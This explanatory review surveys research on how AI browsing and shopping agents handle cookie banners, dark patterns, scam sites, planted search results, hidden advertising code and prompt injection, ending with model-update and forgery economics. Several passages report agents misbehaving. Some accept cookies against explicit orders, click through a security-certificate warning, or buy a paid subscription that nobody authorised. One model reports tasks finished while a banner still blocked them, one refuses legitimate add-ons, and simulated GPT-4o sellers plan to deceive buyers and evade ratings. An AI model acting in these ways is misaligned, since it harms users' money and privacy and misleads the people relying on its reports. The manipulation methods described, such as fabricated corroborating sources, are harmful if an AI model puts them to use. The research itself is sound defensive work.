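For *Invisible Consent*, Saito and colleagues ran 24,120 trials on mock websites where one of nine cookie banner designs blocked the page. Agents built on six models from 2024 and 2025 carried out everyday tasks, such as checking the weather. They received the task alone, the task with an order to deny all cookies, or the task presented as an emergency. When agents answered the banner, they accepted cookies 84.5% of the time with the task alone and 14.4% of the time with the order to deny them.

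| Banner design | Accepted with the task alone | Accepted despite an order to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100% | 46.7% |
| Boxes already ticked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Standard banner | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequences described | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Agents accepted the standard banner 92% of the time, so designs that push users to accept could raise that rate only slightly. Designs that favoured refusal changed it much more. This suggests that agents accept mainly out of habit and do not need to be tricked into it.

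Telling agents to refuse cookies is a better test of whether a banner can make them disobey their users, since an agent with no instructions about cookies can accept them without disobeying. Despite being told to refuse, GPT-4o-mini accepted cookies 46.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.6%, while the other four models accepted them 8% of the time or less. Some of these failures involved banners with no decline button, where the agent may have had no easy way to obey.

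Agents sometimes accept a banner even when they could ignore it. *Machine-Readable Ads* tested three models, all of which refused a blatantly predatory banner. It also tested a banner at the foot of the page that did not get in the way. GPT-4o never accepted this one in ten trials, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted it every time. When an ordinary banner blocked the page, the three models accepted it in 28 of 30 trials. None of them opened the detailed settings.

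The companies that build agents also influence how the agents respond to banners. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked eight browser agents to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. The site's banner made it equally easy to accept or deny all cookies. Four agents (Amazon Nova Act, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use) accepted all cookies in at least one of three settings. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use did so only when the page hid the prices until the visitor answered the banner. One version of Browser Use accepted in every setting because it came with a browser extension that accepts cookies automatically. Of the other four agents, Claude for Chrome and Director rejected the cookies when they had to answer, Comet blocked the banner, and Project Mariner raised it with the user.

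Six of the eight products also failed to show the warning that people would normally see on a harmless test page from Google's list of phishing sites. Browser Use did show a warning about a site's faulty security certificate, but the model clicked through it to finish the task.

Even an agent that tries to refuse cookies may fail. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 privacy and security tasks, including cookie settings, on 28 live websites. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 84.5% of the tasks with directions to the right setting and 82.5% without. On-off switches were a major cause of failure because models tended to click them even when they were already in the right position, which could turn tracking back on. In *BrowserArena* (2025), the text-only model R1 reported finishing its tasks on the live BBC site more often than any other model,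 but it apparently could not tell that a privacy banner was still in the way.

A click on "accept" in a consent banner used to be evidence, though often weak, that a person had agreed to tracking. Saito and colleagues point out that tracking systems often treat an agent's click as permission even if the consent is legally invalid. They also doubt that such clicks meet the EU's requirement for specific and informed consent. As agents answer more banners, a record of consent becomes weaker evidence of what any person wanted.

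### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interests. Examples include a cookie banner with a large "accept" button and a hidden way to refuse, a warranty that a shop adds to the basket without asking, and a false claim that stock is running out. Three teams have tested agents on a wide range of dark patterns.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added dark patterns to 55 live shopping, travel and media sites and tested five agents on 313 tasks. Twenty-nine people did some of the same tasks, and 25 of them thought the dark patterns came from the sites themselves.

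For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites. They ran six agents through 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and 200 people, using 600 tasks on computer-generated pages and 100 on saved copies of real websites. When they removed the dark patterns from the generated pages, the agents completed almost every task.

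| Test | How often the pattern worked on agents | How often it worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| SusBench | 32–38% | 32.5% |
| TrickyArena, single patterns | 12–72%, average 41% | Not tested |
| DECEPTICON, generated pages | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON, copies of real sites | 55–71% | 33% |

In the two studies that included people, SusBench and DECEPTICON, people fell for about a third of the deceptive patterns. Agents did about as well in SusBench but fell for roughly twice as many patterns as people did in DECEPTICON. The choice of models doesn't explain this difference, because both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

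The two studies differ most on false signs of popularity. Agents in SusBench avoided them at least 92% of the time, while agents in DECEPTICON fell for them 60 to 94% of the time, compared with 18% for people. One possible reason is that the false signs in DECEPTICON were more relevant to the task. SusBench's example is a free trial presented as popular, which is of no use to an agent buying a particular item. DECEPTICON's category includes dubious reviews and counts of how many people are viewing an item. An agent looking for the best product has good reason to consider these, so it is more likely to be misled when they are false.

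In SusBench, agents and people both did worst when a page concealed something. Agents avoided preselected options only 13 to 37% of the time, and people 44%. Agents avoided being misled by hidden information, such as an extra fee, 8 to 15% of the time, and people 18%. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as misled if it never opened the text that revealed the fee, so this part of the test measured whether agents looked. None of the differences between people and agents on particular patterns was statistically significant. The people were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, so older or less experienced shoppers might have done worse.

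How well agents avoid misleading advertisements also depends on how they perceive the page. Agents that worked only from screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the page's code avoided 93 to 100%, probably because the code made the close button easier to find. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% of them, while the other agents avoided 45 to 69%. In some cases, the software that marked buttons for the other agents left out the nearby word "Advertisement".

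### Why more capable agents were not always safer

In TrickyArena, the agents that were best at their tasks were among the easiest to mislead. Browser Use completed 76% of tasks when there were no dark patterns and fell for 69% of the patterns. WebArena completed 31% of tasks and fell for only 15% of the patterns, but its low rate reflects failed runs rather than caution. In 67% of its runs with a dark pattern, it avoided the pattern but also failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before the pattern could affect it.

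Cuvin and colleagues found a similar trend across four sizes of the same model, Qwen-2.5-VL. The smallest fell for 38.5% of the dark patterns and the largest for 73.7%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. However, the share of tasks completed also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. These figures imply that the smallest model neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern in about half of its attempts or more, compared with at most 26% for the largest. In the attempts where the smallest model did at least one of the two, it fell for the pattern more than three quarters of the time. The largest model may therefore have fallen for more patterns only because it got stuck less often.

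More reasoning may also make some agents easier to mislead. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the share of patterns that worked rose from 38% to 71%. In one task, which was to buy the best air fryer, the model with the low limit dismissed a pop-up for one of the products as marketing. When given a higher limit, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible sign of quality and bought that product. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 16% to 27%, so the patterns may have worked more often partly because the model got stuck less often. More reasoning made no difference with OpenAI's o3.

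Warnings helped only partly. In DECEPTICON, describing dark patterns to the agents, with examples, reduced the patterns' success by an average of 12%, and having a second model point out the misleading element reduced it by 29%. In a small test by Ersoy and colleagues, agents given specific instructions for avoiding the patterns still fell for 43% of them.

These three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the models that performed better on ordinary tasks were not reliably harder to mislead. The studies do not show that newer models are equally easy to mislead.

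### Scam websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on outright fraud. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites to check that agents were not refusing everything. The agents made 2,262 attempts at tasks on the scam sites.

Some real scams become apparent only after the victim has paid, when the goods never arrive. Wu and colleagues therefore made sure that each scam site showed a clear warning sign before the agent had to commit. The original pages of about half the sites already contained at least part of this sign, and the researchers added it to the rest. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or handing over a password, and the scam as detected if the agent stopped and told the user that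 the site was suspicious.

| Model | Deceived | Detected the scam | Completed the task on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% |

Most of the models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models were available when the study appeared. The study didn't compare the agents with people, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

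The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went along with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The sites that deceived agents most often looked like ordinary businesses asking for an ordinary payment. Half of the scam sites deceived none of the models, while the most deceptive fifth accounted for two thirds of the deceptions.

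In 45% of the deceptions, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private individual, then paid it even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Deceived agents that raised a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any charge below it.

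**Fake badges and reviews.** The scam sites included fake reviews, borrowed trust seals and invented staff pages. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues asked the models whether each site was a scam. The models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. They cited fake signals as grounds for suspicion on nearly all of a sample of 80 sites. Each model picked out between 66 and 92% of the fake licences and seals. The models explained the scam's mechanism on only a third to a half of the sites.

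The fake signals also didn't clearly help the scammers while agents were carrying out tasks. Removing them raised the deception rate by five percentage points, so they may have made agents more suspicious, although the difference could be due to chance. But some kinds of fake signal appeared only on the scam sites, so the study doesn't show whether agents can tell a forged badge from a genuine one.

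Agents rarely looked for more information. Those that were deceived opened an "about", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of 492 cases, and those that detected the scam did so in 88 of 1,700. About half of the detections came before the decisive warning sign appeared on the screen, so the agents were often reacting to a general impression of the site. When the researchers explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

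**Web addresses.** Hiding the site's address raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Agents that detected a scam almost always cited the page's content, and only 3.2% of their warnings relied on the address alone. But in the shopping and search tests by Song and colleagues, a web address was often enough to restore most of a model's preference for a source. Agents may therefore use an address to choose between sources but make little use of it once they are on a site.

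A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams, with advice to check before paying or sharing details, had by far the largest effect. Across the three models that Wu and colleagues tested with it, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points. On tasks involving payments, it fell from 34% to 2%. The three models still completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate sites. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

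These models could evidently recognise most of the scams but did not always do so without a reminder. A warning may work better against scams than against dark patterns because an agent can avoid a scam by stopping, whereas with a dark pattern it has to work around the misleading design and still finish the task.

### Pop-ups, then and now

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) reports an early and much higher figure. When a misleading pop-up was on the screen, agents built on five leading models of the time clicked on it in 86% of their actions. In the main test, the pop-ups referred to the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know. When the pop-ups were written without that knowledge, the click rate fell by an average of 61%.

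Later agents have done better against more ordinary pop-ups. In SusBench, agents avoided 66 to 100% of pop-up advertisements, and people avoided 86%. In ScamWorld, none of the six models complied with fake browser locks or fake system warnings, but each took the harmful step once or twice across the five sites that claimed the visitor's device was infected or broken. These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the 2024 pop-ups also included instructions on what to click, which makes them closer to prompt injection.

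### Has the web become more misleading?

In all the experiments on dark patterns, scams and pop-ups, the researchers chose which misleading features the agents would meet. The results therefore show how susceptible agents are to false signals, but not whether the web now contains more of them. Even if every agent trusted every fake badge, forgers might not make more, because they might not notice the opportunity or might find it too small to pursue.

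Existing counts on live websites don't show that agents have made misleading banners, buttons or badges more common. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes an automated search of 485 websites for privacy-related dark patterns. The software flagged at least one on the homepages of 34% of the sites, and at least one somewhere on 98% of them. The researchers checked 17 of the flagged homepages by hand and confirmed 16. The 98% figure is less certain because the software examined about 11 pages per site, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm.

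Dark patterns were already common before many people used agents. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined. The difference between 76% and 98% is not evidence of a trend, because the two studies covered different sites and counted different things.

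Some site owners have started writing instructions for AI systems into their pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 285 hosts (individual websites or parts of them), or about one host in 87,000. They searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions worded differently. These cases are prompt injections, not misleading banners or badges. They did not count dark patterns aimed at agents, but they describe these as "not yet widely adopted in practice".

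No published study appears to have followed misleading banners, buttons or badges on the same live sites since before agents were common. The most informative result of such a study would be a rise in designs that mislead agents much more often than people, especially on sites that agents visit often.

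## Are sellers and publishers changing pages to win over agents?

If agents favour pages with rankings, quotations or recent dates, even honest sellers have a reason to add them. Once every page has such a feature, it no longer helps an agent tell a good product from a bad one. By late 2026, experiments had shown how much page content can sway agents, and an investigation of Chinese websites had found a large network of promotional articles, some of which AI assistants were citing.

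### Why a place in the answer is worth competing for

A search engine shows a page of links and leaves the choice to the reader. An AI assistant that searches the web reads the pages itself and gives one answer, which may name only a few products. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a shift in what matters to brands, from ranking highly for a search term to being named by a model. If an agent also makes the purchase, sellers of the other products don't make a sale.

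Pages compete for few citations in AI answers. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question on average and cites three. It cites 43.8% of the pages it ranks first, but only 3.5% of those it ranks 11th to 20th. Traditional search links also get fewer clicks when an AI summary appears. 古廿 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, cites Pew Research Center research in which people clicked a traditional Google result 8% of the time with a summary and 15% of the time without one.

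The same article describes a logistics company that became interested in appearing in AI answers after customers asking for quotes said they had found it through an AI. Firms now sell help with this, in packages costing from 9.9 yuan to several thousand. Some promise a place in the top three, although an AI's answer can change with the model, the wording of the question or the user's account.

### What optimisation can achieve

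Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which includes less honest tactics such as link farms. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of GEO, starting with the 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that named it.

Aggarwal and colleagues gave a model the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of the five pages, and measured how much of the model's answer drew on that page, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations worked best, raising a page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. Their study is the main source of the common marketing claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) can raise visibility by "up to 40%".

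In that test, the model had already received the page. On the real web, an assistant has to find it first:

chance of a citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that it finds the page × chance that it cites a page it has found.

Suppose these chances are 50%, 40% and 20%, so the assistant cites the page 4% of the time. A rewrite that raises the last chance to 28% but lowers the second to 25% would reduce citations to 3.5%. Martinez describes a test by Kim and colleagues that included the search step, in which rewriting the main text of pages also reduced final citations, by about 6%.

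Competition also limits the gains. The shares of the five pages in the first experiment add up to 100%, so one page can gain only what the others lose. In a later test by Puerto and colleagues, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more pages adopted the techniques.

Some popular techniques for winning over agents may not help. In an observational comparison of pages with the same rank, *What Drives AI Citations?* found that those with a box about the author, a question-and-answer block or machine-readable labels had slightly lower odds of a citation.

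### What makes an agent recommend a product

A recommendation is worth more to a seller than a citation. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether false pages could make a search agent recommend a product or service. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a product or service for the false pages to promote for each question. They then replaced up to three of the ten search results with fabricated pages and checked whether the agent's final answer recommended what the pages promoted. They tested 13 models on every question with six kinds of manipulation and once with no false pages, for a total of 308 cases per model.

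| What the researchers fabricated | Average success across 13 models | Success with the most easily swayed model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A misleading summary in the search results | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| False facts hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem independent and agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
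| An apparent authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Across all six kinds of manipulation, the success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, and was 0.8% with GPT-5.4-mini. These totals depend on the mix of manipulations, so the rates for each kind are more informative. Hidden commands barely worked on any model, but false evidence worked on most.

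The number of different sources had the largest effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, one supporting source succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the results had little effect. Agreement between sources is normally good evidence, because independent writers are unlikely to make the same mistake. It is much weaker evidence if one person wrote all the sources, and the agents often failed to allow for that.

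Distrust also harms honest sellers. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running agents. When the search results included false sources, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a made-up add-on in all ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But even when the results were genuine, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or its add-ons.

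The researchers guaranteed that the false pages would appear in the results, so these rates do not estimate what happens on the live web. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages, was one of the models tested and judged the answers, although a different model agreed with its judgements on a sample. Several of the 13 models already have successors.

### How much a single false page can do

Hidden commands were weak in that experiment, which fits an earlier argument in *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) that a page can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. For example, a website might offer a ticket for £100 and promise to refund 90% of the price three days later. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket has good reason to accept. If the promise is false, the agent has been misled by a claim it could not check on the page.

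Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. The range fell to 3.3–76.7% when they also received a fact-check, and to 0–50% when they instead received a warning about the source, which worked better than the fact-check for every model. With both, 18 of the 19 models included 10% or less. The models could therefore use evidence against a document when they had it. The test did not measure whether including a document would lead an agent to act on it.

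Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports tests that required longer searches. The company gave two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, 641 difficult questions and wrote a document supporting a wrong answer to each question. When the document was placed directly in the search results, the agents gave that wrong answer about 80% of the time. They also searched less and reported more confidence, even though they often found nothing to support the document.

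When Salesforce instead placed the documents among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Less specific documents, each supporting one fact from the question, succeeded 18.5% of the time. The design favoured the planted documents, because Salesforce wrote them from the questions and the agents answered few questions correctly even without them. On the open web, a publisher rarely knows the exact question and competes with far more than 100,000 pages.

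For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a page on the live web for each of 56 topics with little reliable material about them, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when the page was on a website that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the material that the models cited or used came with a warning.

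A lack of competing pages probably explains much of this. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a similar test in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, while posts about other topics mostly had no such effect. A seller in a small product category is closer to the case of the invented concept, because it may be able to write most of what the web contains about its product, and can do so without saying anything false.

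### Advertisements that machines can read

*Machine-Readable Ads* tested how four agents treat ordinary advertising on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. The researchers added subscription banners and gave the agents tasks such as signing up for a subscription. Three agents worked mainly from the page's code, while the fourth, OpenAI's Operator, worked from images of the screen.

None of the agents clicked a banner that was only an image with a link, even when the image showed a button. When the researchers put a real button over the banner, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o clicked it in seven of ten runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in five. When they instead added text to the code that was not visible on the screen, each of these three agents clicked in at least nine of ten runs. Operator never clicked the banners, with or without the button, because it always used the "Subscribe" link at the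 top of the page.

A change that no human visitor would notice could therefore turn an advertisement that agents ignored into one they almost always used. The task already called for a subscription, so this doesn't mean that the agents would have bought something their users didn't want. More worryingly, when the agents were asked to enter any competitions on the site, which required a paid subscription, GPT-4o and Claude bought one in every run and Gemini did so in seven of ten. The researchers had supplied card details, but nobody had told the agents to spend money.

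The tests covered one copied site and models from 2025 or earlier. They show what an advertiser could gain by changing a page's code, but they don't measure how many have done so. When only machines read an advertisement's text, the user can't compare it with the agent's choice, as they could with a visible advertisement.

### A network of paid articles

The most detailed evidence that publishers have changed what they write comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO firm and noted which accounts published them. They looked up the other brands those accounts promoted, searched for more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as using the same titles as other accounts or posting about a brand within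 a day of at least two others.

Researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms. These accounts had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The researchers had ordered two of the articles themselves and inferred that the rest were paid for. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of articles.

The network mostly promotes ordinary products, such as skincare and liver-support tablets. The articles are often ranked lists that put the client first. Among the main group of accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, these lists grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The network also writes titles that make the lists look relevant and current. The share of lists with the year in the title rose from 11% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. Adding the year takes no effort and need not be false, but it is weak evidence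 that anyone has updated the advice.

**Were the articles written for AI?** Few people probably read them by following the accounts, since the median account on Bilibili had nine followers. The lists also spread as Chinese assistants began to search the web. Most of the growth came from new accounts, and older accounts that stayed active hardly changed. But the articles could also have been meant for people using ordinary search engines, and some of the network's promotion predates AI assistants. Fewer than 1% of titles in 2026 mentioned an assistant. The timing and the firms' own advertising make AI a likely reason for the growth, but they don't show how much of it AI caused.

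**Did the articles reach the assistants?** Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for product recommendations and traced the pages they cited. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the researchers could retrieve, which is a lower bound. Including likely copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%. Including every page that names the client raises it to 20%, which is an upper bound because some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network's articles most, largely from a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

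The effect on recommendations is less clear. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Some of the clients may have deserved to be named. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, which is evidence against the idea that each additional article helps. But the comparison covers only 14 clients, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the campaigns.

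Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand, and many called it the "king" of a supposedly traditional ranking of bicycle makers. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The 188 accounts look like separate sources agreeing with each other, and that kind of agreement persuaded agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

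The network also changed its methods after publicity. In March 2026, a national television programme showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product. Among promotional articles from the main Bilibili accounts, the share with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched formats within days. Some of its new articles warned readers that rankings were misleading, then claimed to explain where the brand really stood. Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients had started asking for something else.

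Much of this promotion is probably illegal. Chinese law requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, so an unlabelled paid article can break it even if every fact in the article is correct.

Assistants may also become less responsive to self-promotion. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, argues that Google now seems to choose which pages to cite separately from which brands to recommend. A company that ranks itself first in its own list could then supply evidence for the rivals it ranks lower.

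### When the sellers are agents too

If businesses let agents run their shops, the agents might find ways to mislead buyers on their own. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and then left a rating.

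| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. In all five runs of the simulation, every seller planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, sellers also showed signs of planning to return under a new identity and leave their old ratings behind.

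The sellers' behaviour was milder than their plans. In an average run, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were low-quality goods sold as high-quality. This fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%) in a second version of the market, where sellers could put down a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved their claim false. But the deposits made little difference to deception when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war.

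The simulation is weak evidence of how often seller agents would cheat in a real market. The sellers' instructions made profit their only objective and allowed them to advertise any quality. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Real sellers who cheat can lose customers, their accounts or a lawsuit. Lei and colleagues show that a seller seeking only profit in the simulated market would cheat every time, so the 13% looks surprisingly low.

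The simulation shows that a model can spot weaknesses in a rating system without being told about them. People spot them too. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before those sellers left the site. Seller agents could therefore make ratings less reliable just by making an existing kind of dishonesty easier to carry out across many shops.

### When optimisation makes signals more informative

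Some changes that attract agents also help buyers. *What Gets Cited* (2026) advises companies to state prices and main specifications, keep dates current, and support claims with evidence. It also suggests giving reviewers missing data and making independent tests possible. An agent comparing two laptops can do more with a battery capacity in watt-hours than with the phrase "all-day power". It can also check some of these facts. For example, a false price usually shows up at checkout.

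Martinez proposes four tests to separate honest optimisation from manipulation. The facts must still be true after the rewrite, and readers must be able to verify the evidence. The page must inform the user without giving hidden commands to the model, and it must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. A shop that adds a correct size chart passes easily. An invented statistic fails. It might still attract as many citations as a real one, because the early experiments on adding statistics did not strictly require them to be true.

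Competition helps buyers when the facts sellers add are true. If every laptop maker publishes accurate battery figures, none gains an advantage from having them, but buyers can compare the laptops more easily. A top-ten list published by each maker would give buyers more to read without adding to what they know about the laptops.

Accurate descriptions in a page's code can also help people who never use an agent. *Machine-Readable Ads* compares designing ads for agents to making them accessible, because agents and blind people's screen readers both depend on text and labels in the code. It cites research in which more than half of banner ads lacked a meaningful description in their code.

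## Can retraining or stronger models keep up with forged signals?

Forged signals would do much less harm if agents learned to recognise them, and developers can teach agents to do this in several ways. They can retrain a model on examples of forgeries and then update every agent that uses it. Newer models can also reason about where a claim comes from and look up facts they didn't learn in training. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov notes that agents that can look up package names might stop inventing them altogether. An agent may not need to have seen a particular forgery before, since a one-sentence warning about scams made agents much harder to deceive in Wu and colleagues' tests.

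### Tests against malicious web pages

AI companies regularly test their models against prompt injection, and the results have improved quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 5. In its safety tests for agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* contrasts the results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. The table adds earlier results from Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* and from VentureBeat.

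| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browsing, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with extra safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
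| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Resistance improved again with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card. These figures cover only Claude models, so they don't show how well agents from OpenAI or Google would do.

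The results mean more if the attackers could adapt by changing an attack after it failed, as a real forger would. The Opus 4.5 test used an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists its coding, computer and browser tests under robustness against adaptive attackers, so the browser result for Opus 5 a month later probably came from a similar test. Even so, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Opus 4.6 results also show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker, and someone who publishes a page that many agents visit gets many attempts.

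Some tests by other researchers are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models during long tasks. A substantial share succeeded, the models rarely refused explicitly, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Protective instructions were the most effective single defence, but their effect on ordinary work varied between models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used 32,187 samples containing real injections found on live web pages over the previous year. Even leading models often flagged harmless content, although a specialised detector was more accurate overall, cheaper and faster.

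Success against prompt injection may not carry over to forged signals. A model can learn not to follow instructions in web page text, whatever the text says. No equally simple rule covers package names, reviews or rankings, because an agent has to rely on some of them to do its job. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that fabricated evidence swayed models far more often than hidden instructions did.

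### How long a forgery can go uncorrected

A model's training data always ends some time before its release. Claude Opus 5 came out in late July 2026 with knowledge that ended in May, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). The full delay in responding to a forgery is longer, because someone first has to discover the forgery and record it where a developer will find it, and users have to switch to the new model.

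In Churilov's data, the first registration of an unpublished invented name came 13 days after the end of April 2026. The median registration came after 89 days, so about half came after Opus 5 was already on sale. If any of those later packages were hostile, Opus 5 could not have learned about them in training.

Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update a model in days, while organisations may take months to change their rules. This speed helps against slow-moving opponents, but one person can register a package name just as quickly. Blocking a known hostile package is faster than retraining, but someone has to notice the problem before either can happen.

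More recent training does not guarantee that a model will use what it learns, either. Churilov's models still suggested names that had hosted malware, although public records of much of that malware predated 2026.

### Mistakes that many models share

Fixing one model leaves a forger free to target the others. This matters most for the 104 package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name, and that they may extend a real naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. Either could lead models from different companies to invent the same name independently.

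Suppose a forger earns 1 from each of five developers' agents and spends 2.5 in total on the forgery, for a profit of 2.5. If one developer fixes its agents, it protects its own users, but the forger still makes a profit of 1.5 and carries on, so the signal remains unreliable. Forgery becomes unprofitable only when a third developer fixes its agents too.

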